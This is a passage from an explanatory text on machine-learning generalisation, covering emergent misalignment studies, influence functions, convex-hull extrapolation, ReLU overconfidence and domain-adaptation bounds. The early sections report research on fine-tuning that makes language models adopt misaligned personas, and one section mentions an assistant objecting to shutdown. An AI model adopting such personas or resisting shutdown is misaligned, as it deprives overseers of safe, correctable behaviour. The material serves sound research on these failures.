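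But the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the same insecure code. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) confines the change in each layer to combinations of a few patterns. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They also tested a penalty on the size of the change and concluded that its structure mattered more than its size. In their view, the misaligned persona is a shortcut that lowers the loss when a method has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately.

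That still fits the idea that training takes the easier route, but which route is easier depends on the method and the data. The effects of training on bad medical advice spread widely even under full fine-tuning. The study covers only one model family, and some of its results come from a single training run.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding the model's earlier safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be the only cause, because a model that had never been trained as an assistant also gave misaligned answers after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code. Erosion also doesn't explain why fine-tuning a model on old bird names leads it to talk about telegraphs.

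### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of harmful answers to new prompts is less mysterious if we measure similarity inside the model. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's internal activity on the training prompts and measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the average tended to get the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. For the original models, it was about −0.07.

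This resembles the nearest-neighbour method, except that the measure of distance comes from the model's earlier training. The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because the researchers correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the layer that worked best. Distance mostly did not predict how answers changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it.

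When Li and colleagues presented the same training content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. The internal patterns linked to misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means the same direction) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. A single "evil" direction therefore can't explain every case, although the advice datasets may share one.

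A prompt's distance from the fine-tuning examples helps predict whether fine-tuning will affect the model's answer, but not what the model has learned. Closeness to the bird questions doesn't explain why the model would answer in a nineteenth-century manner instead of just mentioning old birds. Explaining that also requires knowing which rules the model learns easily.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity in how much behaviour spreads from one subject to another. Let p be the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and q the rate on another. If Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, then approximately

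Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, with the invented values α = −1 and β = 0.6, a rate of 50% on medical questions corresponds to 16% on questions about home repairs, and 84% corresponds to 34%. For each pair of subjects, five models from different families fell close to one line. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay barely altered the line's slope, so these settings reduced how far the lesson spread mainly by weakening the lesson itself. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice but made little difference for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement).

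Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that LoRA rank has little effect seems to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's result, but both findings may hold for the data each study used. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on openly bad advice, which also spread under full fine-tuning in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments.

### Attempts to replicate the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models it appeared consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. They counted the effect as consistent only if models trained on insecure and secure code differed significantly, in the statistical sense, in each of two training runs. Such a strict test could miss effects of a few per cent, like the one Drake and Eberstadt measured, so the other ten models may also have some emergent misalignment.

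They also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training early avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned of the coding task. Betley and colleagues had been doubtful about early stopping because their Qwen model kept improving at the coding task after misalignment appeared. The results may differ because the teams used different models, or because one team required statistical significance while the other tracked gradual changes in probability.

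*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and reports that the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, though susceptibility showed no steady trend by release date. Some models also lost general ability during fine-tuning, which can look like a change in values when a judge scores their answers.

Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers too. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. Most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. Once the researchers made the lengths comparable, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

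### Changing the context of the examples

If the request affects what a model learns from an answer, developers might limit the damage from bad examples by changing the request. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this prevents emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which the technique reduced the rate of emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%.

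Behaviour trained under an instruction can return when a later prompt resembles that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar result with an invented token that marked unsafe examples. Models often still gave misaligned answers when a prompt negated the instruction containing the token.

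To a person, an instruction and its negation differ in the way that matters most, but they share most of their words and may be close together in the model's internal space. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that closeness in that space is a better predictor than textual similarity of which prompts will bring the behaviour back.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with 120 fine-tuned models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They taught four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 standing instructions. The further an instruction moved the model's internal activity from its default state, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that instruction (correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another).

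They also tested by intervention whether the context affects how far a lesson spreads. Before teaching any of the behaviours, they trained a model to respond under a "playful" instruction as it would with no instruction. When they then taught it sycophancy under the playful instruction, the sycophancy rate under that instruction differed from the average under other instructions by only 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the effect clearly depends on the lesson.

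### Tracing an answer to training cases

Most of these experiments compare whole datasets. An *influence function* instead estimates how an output would change if one training case z counted slightly more in training. Let θ be the model's weights, L(z, θ) its loss on z, and f(θ) the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss, and we then add εL(z, θ) to that average.

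At the new minimum, the total gradient must again be zero. If the weights move by Δθ, the gradient of the average loss changes by about HΔθ, where H, the Hessian, is the table of the loss's second derivatives. So HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and the change in f per unit of ε is

I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Without H⁻¹, this would compare gradients directly, as the kernel K does. H⁻¹ emphasizes directions in which changing the weights raises the average loss only slightly.

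For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, which it predicts for every case, and the training outputs are 2, 4 and 9. With half the squared error as the loss, θ* is the mean, 5, and H is 1. The gradient for the case with output 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so its influence on the prediction is 4. Removing one of three cases means setting ε to −1/3, which gives an estimate of 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. The true value is 3, the mean of the remaining outputs. The formula predicts a change in the right direction but too small a change, because it is an approximation for small changes in ε and removing a third of the data is a large one.

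Large networks cause further problems. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and there may be many minima. With a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues replaced H with an approximation that treats the layers separately and breaks each layer's part into smaller factors. They also left out the attention layers and searched only some of the training text. These simplifications let them study models with up to 52 billion weights.

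For the smallest model, with 810 million weights, the most influential texts often just shared words with the answer. For the largest model, they were more often related to the answer by theme. For instance, when an assistant objected to being shut down, influential texts included stories about survival or about artificial intelligence. But influence fell almost to zero when a text had the key phrases in the opposite order, so even the largest model generalised less abstractly than the thematic matches suggest.

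Such rankings may not identify the real causes. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues found that the estimates often poorly match the results of retraining without the case. They better match how the current network would change if we adjusted how much that case counts in training while keeping the network's weights and predictions close to their present values. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly at tasks such as picking out harmful fine-tuning examples, where simply comparing the model's internal activity did better.

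The most direct way to check whether particular training examples influenced an answer is to remove them, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. This is feasible for 6,000 coding examples, but rarely for a large model's pretraining text.

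## Extrapolation beyond the training data

Any learned model may have to handle cases far from its training data, as when a fine-tuned language model is given an unfamiliar prompt. *Interpolation* is prediction inside the region that the training data cover, and *extrapolation* is prediction outside it. Both terms are vague unless we define the region that a finite set of cases covers.

### The convex hull

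The usual choice is the *convex hull* of the training inputs. It contains every weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Suppose a bank has lent to only three people. One was 20 years old with an income of 20,000, one was 60 with an income of 20,000, and one was 60 with an income of 80,000. Their convex hull is the triangle between these three points. A 50-year-old with an income of 40,000 is inside it, because weights of 1/4, 5/12 and 1/3 on the three borrowers give that age and income. A 30-year-old with an income of 60,000 is outside it, even though her age and her income are each within the range the bank has seen. The only weights that sum to 1 and give her age and income are 3/4, −5/12 and 2/3, and one of them is negative.

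### Why nearly every new case falls outside

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that when inputs have more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, even if it comes from the same source. If extrapolation means predicting outside that hull, nearly all prediction from images, sound or text is extrapolation.

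The simplest theorem behind this claim concerns cases drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, uses a bound that Elekes published in 1986. It implies that the probability of a new case falling inside the hull of N earlier ones is at most

N / 2^d.

To prove the bound, let the ball have radius 1 and its centre at 0. Each training case xᵢ defines a smaller ball whose diameter runs from 0 to xᵢ. A point p is in this smaller ball exactly when p · (xᵢ − p) ≥ 0. If p is in the hull, it is a weighted average of the xᵢ, so the same weighted average of the numbers p · (xᵢ − p) is zero, and at least one of them is not negative. So every point of the hull is in at least one of the N smaller balls. Each of these has a radius of at most 1/2 and fills at most 1/2^d of the large ball, so the hull fills at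 most N/2^d of it. In 100 dimensions, even with a trillion training cases, the probability that a new case is in the hull is below one in a billion billion.

Balestriero and colleagues quote a different theorem, which they attribute to Bárány and Füredi. It puts the probability near 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and near 1 if N is above it. The first half follows from Elekes's bound, but the second half can't be right. When N = 2^(d/2), which is above the threshold, the bound allows a probability of at most 2^(−d/2). *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the hull fills most of a high-dimensional ball only when N reaches about d^((d+1)/2). For 100 dimensions that is around 10^101 cases. If each feature follows a bell curve instead, about e^(d/2) cases are enough, or 5 × 10^21. These figures are rough because the results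 are limits for large d, but the error in the quoted theorem doesn't weaken the argument.

Real photos have regularities that random points in a ball lack, and these might bring new photos inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions. Although the curve has only one intrinsic dimension, the number of points needed for a new one to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. They also examined a random selection of the 512 numbers that make up a network's internal description of an image.

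| Test images | Inside the hull, 10 numbers kept | 20 kept | 30 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) had already found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10, this was true both of the pixels and of the 64 numbers a network computes just before its final layer. But the images were not very far outside, and the farthest CIFAR-10 image was about a quarter of the hull's diameter away from it.

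Networks classify most of these test images correctly, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull doesn't indicate poor performance. That follows, but it doesn't show that networks are good at what most people mean by extrapolation. Yousefzadeh separates moderate steps outside the hull from leaving the scope of the training data altogether, as when someone gives a shoe classifier a scan of a liver tumour. Checking whether an input is in the hull can't distinguish these cases, because both are outside it.

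### How the hull depends on the description

Whether a case is inside the hull also depends on how we describe it. Suppose the training data contain only the compass directions 0° and 90°, and the new case is 45°. If we describe each direction by its angle, the new case is inside the hull, because 45 is between 0 and 90. If we use the cosine and sine of the angle instead, the training cases become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new case becomes about (0.71, 0.71). The hull is now the line segment between the two training cases, and the new case is outside it.

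In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) makes this point with two artificial neurons and uses it to answer Balestriero and colleagues. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the last hidden layer, which has 128 units. He then trained an *autoencoder*, a second network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy. Almost all test cases were inside the convex hull of the training cases in this compressed space, though not in the 128-dimensional layer itself.

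With 16 numbers, only about half the test cases were inside the hull, so he could compare them with the cases outside. Distance to the nearest training case predicted correct classification much better than being inside the hull did, and the effect of being inside varied across networks and datasets. The weakest networks, fully connected ones trained on CIFAR-10, were exceptions under some measures of distance. Cases just outside the hull were usually classified correctly, and more often than cases inside it but far from any training case.

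This is a good reason to stop using hull membership as a measure of difficulty. It is less convincing as proof that networks interpolate, because an autoencoder can bend the space and its user chooses the number of dimensions. The test cases also came from the same source as the training cases, and closeness can be misleading when the source changes. A photo with a yellow corner pixel is nearly identical to the same photo with a red one, yet a network that has learned the reversing rule will get it wrong.

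A useful definition of extrapolation must specify which features count and how close the training cases have to be in those features. A photo of a cat on an unusual carpet may be outside the convex hull of the training photos because of thousands of pixels that don't affect the correct label. If the network also ignores the carpet, the photo may require no extrapolation in any sense that matters for the prediction. But if a bank's borrowers are all in their twenties or sixties, the hull of its data includes 45-year-olds even though the bank has no data on anyone near that age.

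### Straight lines far from the data

When an input is far from the training data in the features a network uses, the network's behaviour depends mainly on its design. Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. As we move away from the origin in a fixed direction, the input to a first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so the unit switches on or off at most once. Deeper layers add more switches, but a finite network has finitely many. After the last switch, the network's output changes at a constant rate.

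Joining points on the curve x² with straight lines shows the consequence. Suppose the training cases are x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with outputs 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The last line rises from 9 at x = 3 to 16 at x = 4, so its slope is 7, and extending it gives 7x − 12. This predicts 58 at x = 10 and 688 at x = 100, but the true values are 100 and 10,000. The table also shows the effect of adding more training points between 0 and 4.

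| Rule | x = 3.25 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, x² | 10.563 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lines between points 1 apart | 10.750 | 58 | 688 |
| Lines between points 0.5 apart | 10.625 | 61 | 736 |
| Lines between points 0.1 apart | 10.565 | 63.4 | 774.4 |

Adding training points shrinks the error at x = 3.25, inside the training range, from 0.19 to less than 0.003. The extra points hardly help outside the range, because the last line can only approach the tangent at x = 4, which gives 64 at x = 10 and 784 at x = 100.

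Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that training leads to this kind of straight-line prediction. Let v be any direction from the origin, t the distance travelled along it and h a further step. Then the network's output f satisfies

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β as t → ∞,

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The slope is within ε of β once t is of order 1/ε. The proof requires a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, squared error as the loss, and the idealised training in which the network is infinitely wide and takes infinitely small steps, so that its kernel stays fixed. An infinitely wide network need not have a last switch, so the theorem tells us more than the argument from finitely many switches does.

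Real networks don't meet these conditions, but Xu and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks of various depths and widths. Just outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions along each direction. They failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

Neural networks can extrapolate a linear target. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised network will learn one everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. This condition fails if one feature is constant, like the corner pixel in the cat and dog photos, and in their experiments the errors were then much larger. It can also fail when a spurious correlation means that some combinations of features never occur, as in their example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

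Changing the inputs can also turn a curved target into a linear one. If we give the network z = x² as its input, the training points become (0, 0), (1, 1), (4, 4), (9, 9) and (16, 16), which all lie on one line. Continuing that line gives 100 at x = 10. Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why some networks that operate on graphs can handle much larger graphs than they saw in training. The designers built the nonlinear steps of the task into the architecture or the inputs, so the learned parts only have to be linear.

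Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate badly in different ways. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks on x² between −3 and 3. One used sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, and its predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Another used GELUs, which are smooth relatives of ReLUs and common in language models. A single GELU rises on one side and is flat on the other, but a network usually contains units facing both ways, so its predictions rose on both sides. A similar GELU network predicted values between 1,100 and 1,200 at x = −200 and x = 200, where x² is 40,000.

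Far from the training data, kernel methods with bell-shaped weights predict something close to a default value. Their prediction is the default plus a contribution from each training case that shrinks as e^(−γr²), where r is the distance to that case. If γ is 1 and the default is the average training output, which is 6 for the five points on the curve, the prediction at x = 10 is 6 to many decimal places. The nearest training case is six units away, so its weight is e^(−36), less than one in a quadrillion. This behavior comes from the bell shape, and not every kernel shares it. Xu and colleagues derived their straight lines from a kernel too.

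The predictions of large networks sometimes level off instead of continuing in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues, who found across eight datasets that predictions often drift towards a constant as high-dimensional inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the single answer that would minimise the average training loss. Rocha and colleagues attribute the drift to design features that keep internal values or outputs within bounds, and they limit their claim about runaway predictions to networks without such bounds. If the true value were 6, a constant prediction would do less damage than a prediction of 688, but it would also be harder to recognise as a failure.

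### Why confidence misleads

We might hope that a classifier would at least become less confident far from its training data. ReLU classifiers usually become more confident. A classifier with K classes computes a score fₖ(x) for each, and converts the scores into a confidence in class k by

e^(fₖ(x)) / (e^(f₁(x)) + … + e^(f_K(x))).

Suppose a classifier labels blood tests "sick" or "healthy", and its score for "sick" exceeds its score for "healthy" by 0.5(x − 5), where x is the level of some substance. Levels in the training data run from 0 to 10. The classifier's confidence in "sick" is 50% at a level of 5 and about 92% at 10. At 50, it is about two parts in ten billion short of 100%. Such a reading may well mean that the instrument is broken, but the classifier gives its label a higher confidence than it gives the label of any patient in the training data.

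Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. As an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. This requires only that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes in any of the network's linear regions, a condition nearly every trained network should satisfy. As in the blood test, the gap between the top two scores eventually grows in proportion to distance, and the formula turns a large gap into near certainty. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only increases the distance at which this happens.

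Hein and colleagues also show that, far from the training data, the confidence of a classifier built from bell-shaped functions returns to about 1/K for each of the K classes. Pixel values have a fixed range, so images can't be infinitely far from the training data and the theorem about ReLUs doesn't directly apply to them, but image classifiers are still overconfident in practice. Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score dominates the others far from the data. These methods can help a classifier flag unfamiliar cases, but they don't give it the right answer for them.

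Another common check is to train an *ensemble* of networks with different random starting weights and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This works when chance determines how each network treats the new case, as it can for a constant pixel whose weight never moves from its starting value. It fails when all the networks have the same bias. The three sets of straight lines in the table predict 58, 61 and 63.4 at x = 10. These predictions differ by at most 5.4, but each is wrong by more than 36.

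Rocha and colleagues measured this with the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre of a plane. At distances outside the training range, an ordinary ensemble had an average error of 2.42, but the disagreement among its members was only 9% as large as the error. The networks agreed because they all extrapolated along nearly identical straight lines.

### The exactness thesis

On the basis of such cases, Rocha and colleagues claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something *structurally equivalent* to the mechanism that generated the data. The parts of the model's rule, and the operations that combine them, must correspond to those of the mechanism for every possible input. A program that multiplies x by itself is equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a set of straight lines fitted to the curve is not, however small its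 error between 0 and 4. The criterion applies only to what the model computes when it makes a prediction, so training may involve any amount of approximation and guesswork.

A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates |x| with almost no error. It can represent |x| exactly, as the sum of two ReLUs, one applied to x and one to −x, but it can't represent x² exactly. This suggests that the network fails to extrapolate x² because it can't represent it, since too little data or poor training should affect both functions alike. Being able to represent the target isn't sufficient, though. A network could represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but if its training data covered only three, it would have no information about where the other forty-seven are.

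Rocha and colleagues extend the argument to relations between people or things. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent applies even to families that weren't in the training data. A program that represents each person by a list of fitted numbers has no such list for someone new, so it can't apply the rule to them. Some networks avoid this problem, but according to Rocha and colleagues, that is because a designer kept the identities of individuals out of the part that learns the rule.

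Exact rules also have an advantage in calculations with many steps, because they add no error at any step. If each step of an approximate rule doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001, the total error after 20 steps is about 105.

In the paper's main experiment, the target was sin(x² + y²), a pattern of rings around the centre of a plane. The training data were 1,200 points in one quarter of the plane, at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre. The test points were in the same quarter, at distances between 2.2 and 4. An ensemble of six networks had an average error of more than 4 on the test points, although the target is always between −1 and 1. The researchers also ran a program that tries formulas built from a fixed list of operations. It found sin(x² + y²), with a training error of about 10^(−32), about thirty orders of magnitude lower than that of the next distinct formula.

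If we accept that the pattern repeats, the training data determine the output at 56.3% of the distant test points. Let u = x² + y², which ranges from 1 to 4.84 in the training data and from 4.84 to 16 in the test points. A sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so any u between 7.28 and 11.12, or between 13.57 and 16, gives the same output as some u in the training range. These intervals cover 6.27 of the test range's 11.16, or 56.2%, which is close to the share counted among the actual test points.

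Distance from the training data is a poor guide to which points are settled. A point 3.16 from the centre has u = 10, which is at the same stage of the cycle as u = 3.72 in the training data. A point 2.5 from the centre is much closer to the training region, but it has u = 6.25, and no training case is at that stage. On average, the settled points were farther from the nearest training case than the unsettled ones (1.16 against 0.82), and the six networks disagreed more about them (0.78 against 0.57). Anyone who used distance or disagreement to decide which predictions to withhold would therefore tend to withhold the wrong ones.

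The data alone do not settle these points. The training range covers only about 61% of one cycle, so nothing in the data repeats. The repetition follows from the formula, which the program could find because its list of operations included the sine. When the researchers removed the sine from the list, the best formulas had a far larger training error (0.022), so a user could at least have seen that something was missing. But a rule that equals sin(u) up to u = 5 and reverses afterwards fits the training data just as well as the true one, and only a preference for shorter formulas excludes it. Goodman's riddle therefore applies to exact rules as much as to approximate ones.

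The data were also free of noise, and a short formula had generated them. As far as anyone knows, no comparable formula exists for labels such as "cat" or "will repay". Rocha and colleagues accept that their criterion is not a theorem, and that people put most of the exact structure into today's systems.

### Whether the rule has to be exact

The word "only" is the weakest part of the thesis, as Rocha and colleagues' own experiment with 1/r² shows. They trained an ordinary ensemble of networks and a second ensemble whose networks compute r exactly, then learn from data to approximate the output from r. The second ensemble's error was 0.046 at angles absent from training, compared with 0.049 on familiar cases, but it rose to 4.88 at distances absent from training, twice the ordinary ensemble's error.

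The networks used an approximate rule to predict the points at new angles well, even though those points came from a different distribution. Rocha and colleagues could reply that the exact step dealt with the change of angle, so the fitted step received only familiar values of r. That is fair, but they would be conceding that the whole rule need not match the mechanism. A fitted rule can transfer as long as the inputs it depends on stay within the range where it was accurate.

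A model doesn't have to ignore an irrelevant feature completely, and how closely it must do so depends on how far that feature will move in new cases. Suppose we predict x² using straight lines that join its values at the whole numbers from 0 to 4, and training has also left a weight of 0.01 on an irrelevant feature p that was always 0. Neither part of this rule matches the true mechanism, but if p changes to 1 while x stays between 0 and 4, the error is at most 0.25 from the lines and 0.01 from p, which may be acceptable. If p can reach 1,000, the error from p can grow to 10.

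Defenders of the thesis could insist on a stricter standard. Rocha and colleagues say a fitted model would refute them if it exactly matched a target that isn't made of straight pieces, on shifts that an adversary chooses. By that standard the thesis is nearly true by definition, because an approximation that is slightly wrong on familiar cases won't become exactly right on unfamiliar ones. But a hospital or a bank usually needs only a small enough error on the cases it will meet. For them, exactness matters most when relevant quantities leave their old range, or when small errors build up over many steps.

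## Conditions under which predictions carry over to a new distribution

A model can do worse because the mixture of cases has changed, even when every new case lies within the range of the training data. Suppose a hospital has two diagnostic rules and must choose one for a new clinic. Patients of the same age are alike in both places, but the clinic's patients are older.

| | Under 60 | 60 or over |
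|---|---|---|
| Share of the hospital's data | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the clinic's patients | 30% | 70% |
| Error of rule A | 5% | 30% |
| Error of rule B | 10% | 10% |

On the hospital's data, rule A has an error of 7.5% and rule B an error of 10%, so empirical risk minimisation chooses rule A. At the clinic, rule A's error is 22.5%, while rule B's is still 10%.

### Weighting cases by how common they will be

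*Importance weighting*, the standard remedy for covariate shift, counts each training case x in proportion to

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x),

its new probability divided by its old one. Younger patients get a weight of 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, and older patients get 0.7/0.1, or 7. Rule A's weighted error on the hospital's data is then 0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 30% = 22.5%, which is its error at the clinic, so the hospital will choose rule B. It needs to know the ages of the clinic's patients but not their diagnoses.

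Weighting the training cases works only if the correct output for a given input is the same in the training data and the new distribution. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* lists this among the conditions for correcting a biased sample. Weighting also makes estimates noisier. When the 100 older patients in a set of 1,000 hospital records carry 70% of the weight, the weighted average is only about as precise as an ordinary average over 200 records.

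Weighting fails, as it did for the photos with yellow pixels, if the hospital's records include no older patients. Younger patients then get a weight of 0.3, so the weighted errors are 1.5% for rule A and 3% for rule B. The hospital would choose rule A again, and the calculation would not show that 70% of the clinic's patients had been left out.

Aaronson and colleagues use the overlap between the old and new distributions to calculate how many training cases are enough. Let ρ be the smallest ratio of old to new probability among events with probability at least ε in the new distribution. At the clinic, ρ is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. A rule with an error of ε or more on new cases must then have an error of at least ρε on old ones, so the standard proof for a single distribution still works if we replace ε with ρε. The hospital would need slightly more than seven times as many training cases. It would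 not need to weight them, because the theorem assumes that the target function is in the hypothesis class and that the learner returns a rule with no training error. If older patients never occur in training, ρ is zero and no number of cases is enough.

### A bound with three terms

We can calculate weights for two age groups, but not easily for every possible email or photo. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare the two distributions more coarsely, using only the distinctions that a hypothesis class H can make. For every h in H,

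new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½d + λ.

The old error is the probability that h is wrong on a case from the training distribution. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of old cases and some fraction of new cases. The divergence term, ½d, is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single rule in H achieves.

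To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On new cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on new cases than on old ones. On old cases, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and gives it to a new user. If the filter misclassifies 3% of the old email, the rate at which any two candidate filters disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the old and new email, and the best single filter for both misclassifies 1% of the old and 3% of the new, then the trained filter's error on the new email is at most 3 + 10 + (1 + 3) = 17%.

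The company can estimate ½d without labels by training a classifier to tell old emails from new ones, using rules of the form "these two filters disagree". If the best such classifier is wrong half the time, ½d is zero. If it is wrong 10% of the time, ½d is 0.8. This makes ½d easier to estimate than the usual measure of difference between distributions, which considers every possible set of inputs and generally can't be estimated accurately from a finite sample. λ is harder to estimate because it depends on the correct labels for the new user's mail.

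If the new user labels a few messages, the company can minimise a weighted average of the errors on the new and old messages, with weight α on the new and 1 − α on the old. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the true weighted error differs from the true error on the new user's messages by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the example, equal weights would reduce this bound from 14 points to 7. A larger α reduces it further but relies more on a handful of messages.

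### Tasks that no learner can tell apart

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm that sees labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones can do without a small divergence or a small λ, even if the correct rule is the same for old and new cases.

An example shows why λ must be small. Closely spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The odd-numbered points are the old cases, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the new cases. H consists of threshold rules, which answer 1 below some point and 0 above it. Because old and new cases alternate along the line, the divergence is close to zero. But the new labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and either way a single labelling rule covers both sets, since no point belongs to both. The learner sees the same data in both situations. Whatever it predicts, its error rates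 in the two situations add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

This example also shows that the covariate shift assumption may guarantee little. It requires identical inputs to have the same labels, which is easy to satisfy with data such as photos or emails, where identical inputs almost never recur.

A small λ isn't enough either. Suppose the old cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The new cases all lie above 0.9. A learner that predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it does best on the old cases with a threshold of 0.7, which gives every new case the label 0. With importance weighting, only the old cases above 0.9 count, so the learner moves the threshold to 1 and gives every new case the label 1. Weighting therefore reduces the error on the new cases from 100% to zero if their labels are 1, but raises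 it from zero to 100% if their labels are 0.

The second possibility seems to break the assumption of a single labelling rule, but interleaving old and new points above 0.9, as in the previous example, restores it. In both situations, some threshold has a total error of at most 20%, but the learner can't know which one. So in practice, weighting also depends on the assumption that new cases have the same labels as nearby old cases.

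The difficulty can remain even for a narrower class of problems. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the total number of cases needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings in which most of those cases can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, which are often much easier to collect.

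### Different guarantees for different rules

The three-term bound gives no useful information about the red pixel example. If all the new photos have yellow pixels, the plain rule and the reversing rule go from never disagreeing to always disagreeing, so ½d is 1, its maximum. Yet the plain rule is always right, so λ is zero, and nobody expects one pixel to cause trouble in practice. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that a small divergence is too strict a condition and that real cases virtually never meet it.

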